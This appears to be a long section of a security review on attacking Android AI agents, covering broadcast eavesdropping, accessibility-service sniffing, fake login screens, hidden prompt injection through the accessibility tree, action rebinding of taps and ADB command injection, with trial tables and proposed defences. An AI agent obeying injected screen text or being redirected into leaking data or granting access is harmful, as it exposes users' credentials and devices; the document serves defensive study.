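Professional developers also make the mistake of leaving receivers open, as AdbKeyboard does. *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (Christan, 2026) examined 11 broadcast receivers in apps from Google and the Android Open Source Project. All 11 lacked a check that Christan expected, and tests on a phone running Android 17 confirmed 10 of these gaps. Christan chose receivers that seemed likely to have gaps, so the result can't show how common they are.

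### Addressing the broadcast and restricting the keyboard

An agent's developers can prevent the eavesdropping by addressing the broadcast to AdbKeyboard alone. Android has let senders name a receiving package since version 4.0, and ADB's broadcast command accepts either a package or a single component within it, as Essential Books' *Sending broadcast* describes. Zhang and colleagues recommend naming the component. Naming the package is probably more practical, because a receiver that an app registers while running has no component name. Either way, the developers only have to add one option to a command, without changing the keyboard or the model.

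When The Hacker News checked the public code in July 2026, all three affected projects still used the unrestricted broadcast. Open-AutoGLM asks users to confirm actions that its model flags as sensitive, but an eavesdropping app receives the text as the agent types it, even if the user later refuses to let the agent press Send.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a signature permission, tied to the developer's signing key. The sender can require every receiver to hold the permission, and a copy of the broadcast command's help text on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, lists an option for this. Another app could still register for the action name, but Android would not deliver the text to it. Using a signature permission takes more work than naming a package, because AdbKeyboard comes from an independent developer and the makers of an agent would probably have to build and sign their own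 version.

Both measures control who receives the agent's text, but neither stops another app from sending its own text to the keyboard. Preventing that requires a check in the keyboard's receiver. Android Developers' *Android intent and component security best practices* calls for signature-level permissions on custom receivers, or for closing them to other apps. Closing the receiver would also block ADB. So would a permission tied to the keyboard developer's key, because the ADB shell isn't signed with that key.

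The INJECT_EVENTS permission, which the ADB shell already holds, may be a better choice. A keyboard that required senders to have this permission should still accept an agent's text but ignore a malicious app's. It would also ignore text from the testing apps that AdbKeyboard deliberately supports, so agent developers have a reason to maintain a separate version.

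## Accessibility services that read what an agent types and feed it text

A malicious accessibility service can read what an agent types even if the agent never uses a broadcast. Accessibility also lets attackers feed text to an agent, because many agents read the screen through the accessibility tree and each app describes its own part of that tree. An app can add instructions there that the user never sees, and it doesn't need accessibility access to do so.

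### Attacks on people before there were agents

*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) showed that an app able to both draw over other apps and run an accessibility service can press buttons behind an overlay showing something else, and update the overlay as the user reacts. Overlays alone let an app change what the user sees but not properly follow how the user responds, while an app with only an accessibility service can press buttons, but the user sees the results.

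The researchers described twelve attacks and tested them on a Nexus 5 with Android 6.0.1. Their app could, for example, record the PIN that unlocks the phone, copy two-factor login codes, and install a second app with every permission while the user watched a video. Google Play granted the overlay permission automatically at the time. The app then tricked users into turning on its accessibility service by disguising the necessary taps as three steps in a tutorial. None of the 20 participants in a user study suspected an attack, and none could work out what had happened even after the researchers told them the app was malicious.

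Android 8 made the tutorial trick much harder by removing overlays during the last step of turning on an accessibility service, according to *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility* (Kalysch, Bove and Müller, 2018). An attacker therefore has to persuade the user to turn on the service knowingly. But the confirmation dialog did not reliably warn users of the risk. It warned that TalkBack, Google's screen reader, could observe passwords, but gave no such warning about the researchers' own service, which had more capabilities.

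Kalysch and colleagues also measured how many apps exposed what people typed. They entered fake credentials into popular apps from Google Play while their service listened in the background. Of the 803 apps with a login screen, 95.6 percent were vulnerable. The figure for finance apps was 84.9 percent. *AccessiLeaks* (2019) reported that 72 percent of the top finance apps and 80 percent of the top social media apps were open to eavesdropping through accessibility.

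### Reading text as the agent types it

According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityEvent*, accessibility services can receive an event each time the text in a field changes. The event includes the new text, the previous text, and the number of characters added or removed. A screen reader uses this information to tell a blind user what they have typed, but a malicious service can use it to keep a copy of the text.

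These events come from the app that owns the text field, so it makes little difference how the text was entered. Zhang and colleagues captured text in all 20 trials against each of the five frameworks, including AppAgent and AppAgentX, which don't use broadcasts.

The trials reused the calendar task from the broadcast test. A trial succeeded if the service captured the payee's name. Zhang and colleagues call the attack "credential sniffing", but the agents weren't entering credentials. A calendar entry goes into an ordinary text field, as do most messages, addresses and searches. The result is strong evidence that a malicious service can read what an agent types into such fields, but much weaker evidence that it can read passwords.

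### Password fields are a partial exception

Zhang and colleagues write that Android exposes the actual text "even for password fields", but they didn't test this claim. Android's documentation and source code suggest the leak is more limited.

Fratantonio and colleagues quote an older version of the documentation, which said that events from a password field do not contain the password. The current overview doesn't repeat this. In Android 8, Google retired a setting that controlled whether the phone spoke passwords aloud. Android Developers now says apps should ignore that setting and always give accessibility services complete information.

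Android developer Phil Weaver decided that this went too far. His change *Hiding text from obscured text fields* stopped Android from including a hidden field's previous text in the event, because a screen reader could speak a password that wasn't visible on the screen. His later change, *Use on-screen text in a11y text changed event*, restored this part of the event but filled it with the text as it appears on the screen. A service would then receive dots wherever a person looking at the phone would see dots.

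Android shows the characters in a password field as dots, but it can briefly show the last one typed so that the user can check it. Kalysch and colleagues found that the character stays visible for 1.5 seconds, and that accessibility events sent during that time include it in plain text. Their service could collect these characters and reconstruct the whole password. The attack worked on Android 7.0 to 8.1, and Google rated the problem low severity.

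It isn't clear whether the same leak exists on Android 14 and 15, the versions Zhang and colleagues studied. In 2023, Lei, Ling and colleagues wrote in *Do Not Give A Dog Bread Every Time He Wags His Tail* that Google had added several countermeasures against password theft through accessibility. They also presented a new attack that gets around these countermeasures, so password fields were still not secure.

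How much of a password leaks may also depend on how the agent types. ADB's typing command simulates separate key presses, so each character could appear for a moment. AdbKeyboard receives a whole string and can enter it at once, so a service should then be able to read at most the last character. Open-AutoGLM, which uses AdbKeyboard, would then be less exposed to this leak than AppAgent, which uses ADB's command, although Open-AutoGLM's broadcast already exposes the password. Zhang and colleagues tested neither case.

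Turning off the brief display of typed characters should prevent the leak, but the setting that controls it may soon depend on the kind of keyboard. Android Developers' *ShowSecretsSetting* describes separate settings for physical and touch input in Android API level 37. An agent's user would need to know which one applies to simulated typing.

Even if password fields were perfectly hidden, a malicious service could still read a lot of sensitive text. Many login screens have a button that reveals the password, and apps often accept verification codes and card numbers in ordinary fields.

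Zhang and colleagues recommend countering this attack by protecting shared memory and deleting temporary files. These measures seem meant for a different attack, because they wouldn't stop Android from sending text-change events. An app's developers can do more by marking a field as sensitive, which limits its events to services that declare themselves accessibility tools.

An agent could also check which accessibility services are active before it types anything private, and warn the user about any it doesn't recognise. The PC frameworks should show this warning on the computer. Kalysch and colleagues found two apps that showed such a warning on the phone, where a malicious service could press the button to dismiss it.

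### A copy of the login screen

Zhang and colleagues' malicious app also used its accessibility service to detect when WeChat opened. Within 50 milliseconds, it placed a copy of WeChat's login screen over the real app. The agent captured the screen, recognised a login form and filled it in. In a real attack, the app would send the credentials to the attacker and close the copy, leaving WeChat in view.

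All five frameworks entered credentials into the copy in 20 out of 20 trials. Streaming the screenshot didn't protect MobA, because the fake screen was on the display. Open-AutoGLM can ask the user to take over at a login screen, but it evidently didn't here. A handover might not have helped, since the user would have faced the same fake screen.

The agents' task was to log in to WeChat, so they had reason to expect a login form. The trials don't show whether an agent would react differently if WeChat suddenly asked for a password while the agent was writing to John.

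Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack is particularly effective because agents lack the scepticism a person might show. *Cloak and Dagger* gives this only limited support, since its results suggest that people may be just as easy to fool if the copy is good enough. Fratantonio and colleagues asked 20 participants to log in to Facebook twice, once normally and once with fake fields drawn over the real ones. Eighteen noticed no difference. The other two saw glitches caused by bugs in the fake fields but didn't suspect an attack. When they repeated the test, knowing that one of the logins was fake, they couldn't tell which.

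The fake Facebook fields passed the stolen password to the real app and pressed its login button, so the participant was logged in as expected. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the copy disappears and the real WeChat still requires a login. A person might be suspicious about being asked twice, but an agent would probably just log in again, perhaps while its user was doing something else.

Agents have one advantage over people, which is that software can check which app is in the foreground without judging by appearance. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the foreground screen before and after each action and keeping a list of the apps a task should involve. Their fake login screen belonged to the malicious app, so a check just before typing should have exposed it even if it looked just like WeChat. Fields drawn as overlays, as in the Facebook attack, could still pass this check because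 the real app stays in the foreground underneath them.

### If the attacker already controls the phone

Event sniffing and fake login screens both require a malicious accessibility service, which is dangerous even without an agent. For event sniffing, the agent adds little to that danger, since the service in the calendar test would have captured the same name if the user had typed it.

An agent can expose passwords to an accessibility service that wouldn't otherwise get them. Kalysch and colleagues recommend fingerprint login as a defence, because the user then types no password for the service to capture. An agent has no fingerprint, so its user may put the password in the request instead. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an agent to pay a WeChat bill and includes the payment password. The agent then enters the password when a suitable field appears, and the user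 may not be watching.

Agents may also make it easier for attackers to obtain accessibility access. Fratantonio and colleagues examined 4,455 popular apps in 2017 and found that only 24 used an accessibility service. An agent such as AutoGLM needs one to work as an ordinary app, so a malicious app that calls itself an AI assistant has a much more plausible reason to request access than a torch app does. This seems a real drawback of building agents on accessibility services, though none of these studies measured it.

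Malware can also use an AI model without attacking anyone's agent. In February 2026, the security company ESET described PromptSpy, Android malware that sent descriptions of the screen to Google's Gemini model. Gemini replied with where to tap to keep PromptSpy in the list of recent apps, and PromptSpy made the taps through its own accessibility service. It was in effect a criminal's own small mobile agent. It didn't need the phone's owner to have installed one, so it isn't evidence that criminals have begun to attack agents.

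### Text that only the agent reads

The objection fails when an app puts instructions in the accessibility tree, because the app only has to describe its own screen and doesn't need access to anything outside itself.

The tree often includes text that sighted users don't see. For example, a button that shows only a paper plane might have the description "Send", which a screen reader speaks aloud. Android doesn't check that these descriptions are accurate. If an agent passes them to its model with the rest of the screen, an app can use them for indirect prompt injection.

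*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two frameworks that run on a computer and rely mainly on the accessibility tree. Each framework was run with two models whose weights anyone can download, Google's Gemma4:31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6:35B. The phones were Samsungs running Android 13 or 16.

In each trial, the agent received an ordinary request, such as summarising a shopping list. During the task, it encountered text with instructions to open Android's settings, find the phone's build number and include it in its answer. The build number is harmless, but an agent has no reason to look for it during such a task. Ordinary mistakes are therefore unlikely to have inflated the results, although they may have done so in Guo and colleagues' tests of altered screenshots.

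The researchers placed the text in eight locations that an agent might encounter on the phone. They added a ninth for MobileRun, which can store a guide to using an app and consult it while planning. They altered the Gmail guide to include a request for an unauthorised action in that app.

Each combination was run five times, for a total of 420 trials. MobileRun had four configurations, with or without screenshots and with or without a separate planning stage. The ninth route was possible only with planning, so MobileRun accounted for 340 trials. Mobile-Use accounted for the other 80, all in a single configuration with screenshots.

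The table gives the number of trials in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

| Where the agent met the text | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 16/20 | 5/20 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| Overlay in the browser it was using | 15/20 | 4/20 | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| Browser overlay during a task in another app | 10/20 | 1/20 | 3/5 | 0/5 |
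| Hidden element in an app | 19/20 | 13/20 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 19/20 | 12/20 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| Description of a calendar event | 14/20 | 12/20 | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| Shopping list in a notes app | 18/20 | 18/20 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Notes field of a contact | 17/20 | 13/20 | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| Stored guide to an app | 10/10 | 10/10 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Average success rate across routes | 0.822 | 0.544 | 0.750 | 0.150 |

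### What the averages conceal

The stored guide raises MobileRun's averages, but it doesn't pass through the accessibility tree, so an app on the phone would need another way to change it. Without the guide's results, MobileRun's average falls to 0.80 with Gemma and 0.49 with Qwen.

Deivasigamani and colleagues conclude that Mobile-Use appears more robust overall than MobileRun. A fairer comparison includes only the eight shared routes and the MobileRun configurations that used screenshots. In that comparison, attacks on Gemma succeeded about 74 percent of the time in MobileRun and 75 percent in Mobile-Use, so the framework made no visible difference. With Qwen, the rates were 44 percent in MobileRun and 15 percent in Mobile-Use. Mobile-Use's design therefore seems to have helped only when the model was already more resistant.

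Success rates also leave out attacks that partly succeeded. The researchers recorded when an agent adopted the injected instruction in its reasoning or plan, and when it took at least one step towards carrying it out. With Mobile-Use and Qwen, the agent adopted the instruction in 32.5 percent of trials and acted on it in 27.5 percent, but completed the task in only 15 percent. An agent that opens the wrong app and then gives up does little harm in this experiment, but one step might be enough if the attacker asked for a single tap on a payment button.

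Attacks through notifications and overlays worked less well than text inside the content the user had asked about. In MobileRun with Qwen, they succeeded in 10 of 60 trials, compared with 68 of 100 for the five routes through app content. The wording may explain some of this difference. For the web page, calendar, notes and contact, the researchers adapted the text to the task, for example by presenting the build number as the last item on the shopping list. The notifications and overlays used a more general demand, which was easier to recognise as unrelated to the task.

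For MobileRun with Qwen, the hidden element succeeded 13 times in 20 and the notifications 5 times in 20, even though both used essentially the same general wording. The user had asked the agent to summarise that app's contents, so the model may have treated everything in the app's tree as relevant. This also limits the attack, because the hypothetical wallpaper app would have to get the agent to open it or find another way to show the agent its text.

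With only five trials per combination, five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as about 55 percent, and zero successes with a rate as high as about 45 percent. The zeros for Mobile-Use with Qwen therefore don't show that those routes are safe. Deivasigamani and colleagues also caution that earlier trials may have left traces, such as an open settings page, that made later ones easier. They tested no commercial models, the newest of which may resist such instructions better.

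### Adding a screenshot

Giving agents a screenshot along with the tree didn't make hidden elements less effective in MobileRun. Across both models, the hidden-element attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials without screenshots and in 16 of 20 with them. An agent with both inputs could notice the hidden element, because its text appears in the tree but not in the screenshot. Presumably the models treated the screenshot as extra information about the task, and nothing prompted them to compare it with the tree.

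Screenshots had mixed effects across all the routes:

| Model and configuration in MobileRun | Success without screenshots | Success with screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no planning stage | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gemma, with planning | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, no planning stage | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Qwen, with planning | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The one large improvement, for Gemma with planning, came mostly from notifications and overlays. Successful attacks through an overlay in the browser fell from five out of five to none. But in four of those five trials with screenshots, the agent still adopted the attacker's instruction without acting on it, so the margin of safety was thin. The result also comes from only a handful of trials.

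### Keeping app text from changing the task

Software could compare the tree with the screenshot before the model sees either, and flag text that appears only in the tree, as Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest for hidden elements. This would also flag legitimate descriptions of buttons and images, so the agent couldn't discard all flagged text. A milder rule might let the agent use hidden text to identify a button but not follow instructions in it. Neither approach would stop the attacks through web pages, calendars, notes and contacts, where the text is visible to anyone who reads that far.

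The researchers also propose checking each move to another app against the user's request. An agent summarising a note shouldn't need to open Android's settings, and the framework could block that step or ask the user. This would probably have stopped all eight attacks that arrived through the phone's screen, because each sent the agent to the settings. An attacker who expected the check could choose an action inside the same app, such as sending John's message to someone else.

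A more general defence is to record where each piece of text came from and prevent app content from changing the plan. The agent could report a note's contents, but only the user could give it a new task. This record is easier to keep for apps than for websites, since the accessibility tree doesn't reliably identify the site behind a passage. The rule is also hard to apply when the user asks the agent to follow something on the screen, such as a recipe or the steps for returning a parcel. Deivasigamani and colleagues have not yet tested any of these defences across their benchmark.

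## Taps that land in a different app from the one the agent saw

An attacker can redirect an agent without giving it any instructions. In January 2026, researchers described an attack on Android agents that they called action rebinding. The agent looks at a harmless screen in the attacker's app. While the model is still working out which button to tap, the attacker's app opens a different app. The agent then taps the spot it chose on the first screen, and Android delivers the tap to whatever is now at those coordinates.

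Suppose a user asks an agent to save a shopping list in a notes app that happens to be malicious. The agent sees a "Continue" button and decides to tap it. By the time it taps, the phone's messaging app is in front, with its Send button in the same place.

The screenshot is unaltered, and the model's decision was reasonable for the screen shown. The second app is real and fully visible, unlike the transparent overlays that Wu and colleagues describe. A filter that looks for malicious text therefore finds none.

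### How long the window lasts

The observation-to-action window is the time between the agent's observation of the screen and its action. It is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap, like the one between saving a screenshot and copying it to a PC, but it lasts seconds rather than a fraction of a second because it includes the model's inference time.

The researchers timed five agents on three tasks each and averaged ten runs per task. The averages ranged from 4.18 seconds for AutoGLM to 15.43 seconds for Mobile-Agent-v3. AutoGLM's shortest average gives this timeline:

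| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The malicious app comes to the front |
| 0.42 s | The agent captures the screen |
| 0.42 to 4.60 s | The model decides what to do |
| 4.60 s | The agent taps |

The agent captured the screen at 0.42 seconds and tapped at 4.60, leaving the malicious app a window of 4.18 seconds to open the messaging app. If it does so two seconds after the start, the messaging app has been in front for 2.6 seconds when the tap arrives. If it switches before the capture, the agent sees the messaging app and plans accordingly. If it switches after the tap, the tap has already landed harmlessly in the malicious app. On the same task, Mobile-Agent-v3 captured the screen at 3.45 seconds and tapped at 18.88, a window of 15.43 seconds.

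Desktop agents have a similar gap between seeing the screen and acting on it. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* reports an average gap of 6.51 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 over ten tasks on a Linux computer, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A faster model would narrow the gap, but it would have to be far faster to close it, because a computer can draw a new window in tens of milliseconds.

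### Six agents and fifteen tasks

The researchers added the attack to an open-source notes app and left its normal functions working. They tested it on Android 15 against six agents: Mobile-Agent-v3, AppAgent, AutoGLM, Mobile-Use, Droidrun and MobiAgent. AutoGLM used its own model, and the agents that let the researchers choose a model used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus.

The fifteen tasks included taking a photo, sending a text message, turning on a VPN, uninstalling an app and buying something online. The malicious app had no permission to do these things itself.

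Attacks that redirected a single tap succeeded every time against all six agents. The researchers don't say how many attempts this covers, but the result is unsurprising because Android delivers a tap to whichever app is in front.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average window, by task | Tapped the planned button | Returned to the malicious app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 15 of 15 | 10.96–15.43 s | 100% | 100% |
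| Droidrun | 15 of 15 | 10.95–11.98 s | 97.5% | 100% |
| Mobile-Use | 14 of 14 | 9.90–11.19 s | 100% | 45.7% |
| MobiAgent | 13 of 14 | 5.50–5.58 s | 87.5% | 100% |
| AutoGLM | 13 of 15 | 4.18–5.18 s | 90.0% | 45.7% |
| AppAgent | 10 of 15 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Mobile-Use and MobiAgent could not do the shopping task, which leaves 88 combinations of agent and task. The attack worked in 80 of them. The results record whether an agent completed each task, not how often, so they are better evidence that the attack can work than of how likely it is to work. Confirmation dialogs did not reliably stop the attack.

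The last two columns cover chains, in which the attacker needs several taps in a row. After each redirected tap, the agent has to return to the malicious app to be shown another button. Agents often do this unprompted. They capture the screen, see that the wrong app is open, conclude that something went wrong and reopen the app they were using. This behaviour is useful in an ordinary task, but here it lets the attacker redirect another tap.

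Mobile-Use and AutoGLM returned to the previous app less often because they tended to press the back button, which doesn't always lead there. They returned 45.7 percent of the time, which looks like 32 returns out of 70. If each return succeeded independently at that rate, a chain needing two returns would succeed about 21 percent of the time, and one needing seven less than 1 percent of the time. But the failures probably cluster on particular screens. The researchers also found a way to raise the rate, which may be why AutoGLM still completed six of the seven tasks that needed more than one tap.

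AppAgent failed five of those seven. The researchers say it can't support chains because of how it chooses where to tap, which is hard to reconcile with the two it completed. They also chose target apps that keep their place when another app comes to the front, and a chain would fail in an app that returns to its opening screen instead.

A single redirected tap can have lasting consequences. With all six agents, one was enough to approve a request for access to the photo album. The researchers also noticed that agents that landed in Android's accessibility settings often turned on the malicious app's service, apparently mistaking this for part of the app's setup. They give no success rate. But if this happens even occasionally, an app that starts without permissions could gain the accessibility access that event sniffing and fake login screens require, and keep it after the agent has finished.

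### Why the app needs no dangerous permission

To redirect a single tap, the malicious app needs none of the runtime permissions that Android labels "dangerous", such as those for the camera, contacts and text messages.

The attacking app only opens another app. Shopping apps do the same when they send a customer to a payment app, and so does any app with a Share button. According to Google, Android has restricted apps in the background from opening screens since version 10, but an app with a visible window may still do so. The agent, acting as a confused deputy, makes the tap with its own accessibility access or ADB connection.

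The background restriction explains why the malicious app has to be on the screen at the start. Google lists exceptions, including the phone's current keyboard and any app with permission to draw over others. An app with that permission could perhaps switch apps from the background while the agent worked in an app such as WeChat. But it wouldn't control the screen the agent saw, so it would have to wait for a tap that happened to fall in a useful place.

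Google has added rules against a related attack, in which a malicious app inserts its own screen among a legitimate app's screens. The rules allow only the app whose screen is on top to bring a different task to the front. They seem to do little to prevent action rebinding, because the malicious app is on top when it makes the switch.

None of the 67 malware scanners on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged the test app. This is a fairly weak test, since scanners are best at recognising malware that somebody has already reported, but the results suggest that the app's code looks ordinary. A third tool, MobSF, classed the app's request to post notifications as dangerous. The claim that the attack needs no dangerous permission is therefore more accurate for single taps than for every chain.

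Unlike an app that alters screenshots, an app built for action rebinding also has no request for all-files access to justify to Google Play.

### What the attacker has to arrange beforehand

This attack is limited because the user must send the agent to the malicious app, whereas the broadcast and screenshot attacks work from the background while the agent uses another app. Most people probably want agents to operate well-known apps for messaging, shopping and travel. But the researchers' malicious app was a working notes app, so a user would have had no reason to avoid it. An agent that launches apps with implicit intents might also open the malicious app by accident, although the researchers' attack didn't depend on this.

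The attacker also has to know where the target button will be. The researchers worked this out in advance for their device and Android version. Screen size, text size, language and app updates all affect where buttons appear, so an attack prepared for one phone may miss on another. The paper lists the test phone as a "Pixel 14", a model that doesn't exist, so it's hard to judge how well the measured positions would apply to other phones.

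Small differences in where an agent clicks can determine whether it hits an attacker's window. In one attack from *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, a hidden window 80 pixels high appeared over a "Place Order" button after the agent had captured the screen. The author had positioned the window to suit Claude Opus 4.6, and it caught all 45 of Claude's clicks. GPT-4o aimed about 50 pixels lower, and the window caught 57.8 percent of its clicks. Qwen3.6-Plus missed the window by 5 to 20 pixels every time. The author argues that an attacker could restore the success rate by moving the window to suit each model. That is probably right, but the attacker would need to know which model was in use.

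Timing is much less of an obstacle. The malicious app can't see when the agent captures the screen, so it has to rely on earlier measurements. The researchers describe the windows as stable, which seems generous for Mobile-Agent-v3, whose average varied by more than four seconds between tasks. But the switch only has to happen somewhere inside the window. Going by the averages, the windows of all five timed agents overlap, so an attacker might not need to know which one was running.

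Anyone watching the phone would see a different app open. This protects users who supervise each step, but people presumably use agents to avoid that supervision.

### Looking again before the tap

An agent can record which app is in front when it captures the screen, check with Android again just before it taps, and cancel the tap if the app has changed. This should catch any switch from one app to another, and it requires no extra call to the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar comparison to defend against fake login screens.

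The best measurements of such rechecks come from desktop computers. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* tested a recheck that takes a new screenshot just before each click. It compares a 160-by-160-pixel square around the target with the same square in the original screenshot, then compares the rest of the screen, then looks for new windows with suspicious titles. If any check fails, the agent doesn't click. The procedure adds less than a tenth of a second.

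These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| What appeared after the first screenshot | Clicks redirected without the recheck | Changes caught by the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Banner in the corner of the screen | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Dialog in the centre | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Window covering the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Window over the target button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Transparent element in the web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

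The study's main result, taken from the first four rows, is 180 interceptions in 180 trials. Half of those trials used banners and dialogs that hadn't redirected any clicks, so only the 90 trials with the other two kinds of window should count. All 90 of those were interceptions, which is still a very good result.

The recheck cancelled the click when the corner banner appeared, even though the banner didn't affect the target button. A real message notification would presumably have had the same effect. The study's 30 trials without an attacker produced no false alarms, but the true rate could still be nearly 10 percent. Even at 5 percent, an agent that takes 20 steps would stop needlessly in about two tasks out of three. Phones receive notifications all day, so asking Android for the name of the foreground app seems more practical than comparing the whole screen.

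In the last row, the page gained a transparent element that captured the click and submitted the form to the attacker. The two screenshots were identical, and an animation accidentally caused the one interception. Checking the foreground app's name would also fail here, and against a transparent overlay on a phone. Action rebinding is easier to detect because it replaces the whole screen with another app's.

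### The gap that remains

Rechecking the screen before a tap shortens the time an attacker has to change it but can't eliminate that time, because the check and the tap are still separate steps. The desktop attacks always made their change one second after the first screenshot, long before the recheck, so their results don't cover changes made between the recheck and the tap.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of recheck on agents that operate web browsers. The recheck monitors the page's structure and layout while the model is thinking, and cancels the action if either changes. This cut the gap from roughly 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds. In 1,000 trials where the page changed 13 seconds after the first observation, the attack succeeded twice. In another 1,000, where the page changed at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds, the attack succeeded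 three times.

They also derived an upper limit for a simplified case. Suppose the model's reply is equally likely to arrive at any moment between *a* and *b* seconds, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds. If *w* is shorter than the spread of reply times, an attacker who chooses the best possible moment succeeds with probability

*w* / (*b* − *a*).

With *w* = 0.13, *a* = 10 and *b* = 15, this gives a success rate of 2.6 percent. The measured rate was about a tenth of that, perhaps because the real reply times were more spread out than estimated.

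Under the formula, the protection also depends on the agent's reply time being unpredictable. If a phone agent's reply time varied by only one second, the same gap would give the attacker a 13 percent chance. The gap would probably be similar in the PC frameworks, because a recheck over ADB would need at least one command to identify the foreground app and another to tap.

If the agent quietly reopens the malicious app after a failed check and tries again, it gives the attacker another chance to exploit the gap. Similarly, in the action rebinding research, restricting agents to particular apps made the attack more reliable, because the agents treated the unexpected app as an error and went straight back to the malicious one. An agent that finds another app in front just before a tap should probably stop and tell the user, at least if it didn't open that app itself.

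Jiang and colleagues warned the agent in its instructions that pages might change, but every attack still worked because the model had already given its answer by the time the screen changed. Waiting for the screen to settle before capturing it doesn't stop the attack either, since the malicious app can wait until the capture is over to change the screen.

Their recheck, by contrast, prevented all the redirections in 14 test cases, each run ten times. This result counts only wrong actions, so an agent that cancelled everything would score just as well. Some cases used live pages such as Yahoo Finance, where prices change every few seconds, so the agent may often have stopped without finishing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses.

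### Tying a tap to a button or an app

A tap at a pair of coordinates goes to whatever is at that spot. An agent can avoid this by naming the button it wants. Jiang and colleagues tested ten browser agents against attacks that moved or covered a button. The three that consistently acted on named page elements resisted every one of these attacks, and the other seven resisted none. When a named element disappears, the action usually fails, which is much better than clicking something else.

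AppAgent and Droidrun both find buttons in a structured description of the screen, but they then tap the coordinates of the button's centre, so action rebinding still works on them. An agent that runs as an accessibility service could instead have Android click the specific button it found. If another app had come to the front, the click should either reach the original button or fail. This change seems worthwhile for agents that already use the accessibility tree, but it is harder for agents like AutoGLM that work only from screenshots.

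Even if the agent names the right button, pressing it may no longer do what the user wanted. In one browser test, ten agents were each asked to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was generating its response, and all ten bought the ticket anyway. On a phone, the fare in a taxi app could also change without any attacker. To catch this, the agent would have to read the price again just before confirming the purchase.

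Android can also limit an agent's actions to particular apps. utzcoz (2026), a developer who analysed Android's source code, describes a framework called ComputerControl that runs the agent's apps on a separate virtual display with its own virtual touchscreen. The agent lists the apps it will operate when it starts a session, and in strict mode Android allows only those apps to open on the virtual display. If the malicious notes app tried to open the messaging app there, Android should block it, so the agent's tap would not reach the messaging app.

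Strict mode depends on a feature flag, a switch in Android's code that can be on or off in a given build. When the flag is off, nearly any app can open on the virtual display, but Android still blocks the component that shows permission prompts, as it does in strict mode. That block alone should stop the redirected taps that gave the notes app access to photos. Even in strict mode, if a task needs several apps, a malicious app on the list could still switch to another app on the list.

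Google's Gemini appears to work along these lines. Google says its automation feature runs the necessary app in a "secure, virtual window" and can reach only a limited set of apps. Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, published in May 2026, adds that Gemini needs the user's permission to work in an app and is designed to ask for confirmation before a purchase. The first version worked only with selected food, grocery and taxi apps, so a user could not have sent it to an unknown notes app. Neither Google page gives test results for action rebinding.

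This protection reached few people at first. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the feature is available only on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones in the United States and on Galaxy S26 phones in Korea. Android also reserves ComputerControl for agents signed with certificates it recognises, according to utzcoz, so the makers of AutoGLM or Droidrun can't simply adopt it.

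For browsers, Jiang and colleagues propose a command that lets an agent submit a click together with a condition, such as the identity of the target. The browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held. A phone version could let the agent send a tap that is valid only for a named app. Android would check that name against the app under the tap at the moment of delivery, leaving no time to switch apps between the check and the tap. Until independent agents have such a command, their developers can at least check the foreground app before every tap.

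## From an app on the phone to commands on the controlling PC

A redirected tap does its damage on the phone, but attacks on PC frameworks can also reach the controlling PC, which runs the agent and controls the phone over ADB. In four of the five frameworks that Zhang and colleagues tested, text supplied by an attacker could end up as a command on that PC.

### Debugging left on for daily use

App developers can turn off USB debugging when they finish testing an app, but someone who uses a PC-driven agent every day needs it every day and will probably leave it on. Open-AutoGLM's setup guide includes steps for enabling it, and Microsoft's *Quick Start* for the Android version of its UFO agent requires it on physical phones.

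Once the user has approved a computer, any program on it can use the connection, and Android doesn't ask again before a command copies a photo or installs an app. If the agent asks for confirmation before a sensitive step, that request comes from the agent's own software, so another program on the PC can send commands without triggering it. Malware on the PC may therefore also get control of the phone.

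In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that work entirely through ADB and never look at the screen. The tasks give some idea of how much the PC can do. They included deleting every app installation file in the Downloads folder, finding out whether anyone had texted during the user's meetings, and listing the apps that may use the phone's location.

Some of this probably depended on the test environment. The benchmarks run on emulators (simulated phones), which often give ADB full root access. On an ordinary phone, ADB can't normally read another app's private database, but it can still open the app, operate it and take screenshots.

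Makers of testing software have been more careful with this authority. Appium, a widely used tool for automated app tests, can pass shell commands to a phone for another program. Appium's *How To Execute Shell Commands On The Remote Device* calls this potentially insecure, and the feature is off unless someone starts the server with a special option.

### How text on the phone becomes a command

To type something on the phone, a PC framework builds an ADB command that includes the text chosen by the model. AppAgent passes this command as a single line to the PC's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Shells treat some punctuation as instructions, for example to end one command and start another. If the model's text contains such punctuation, the shell may run part of the text as a separate command on the PC.

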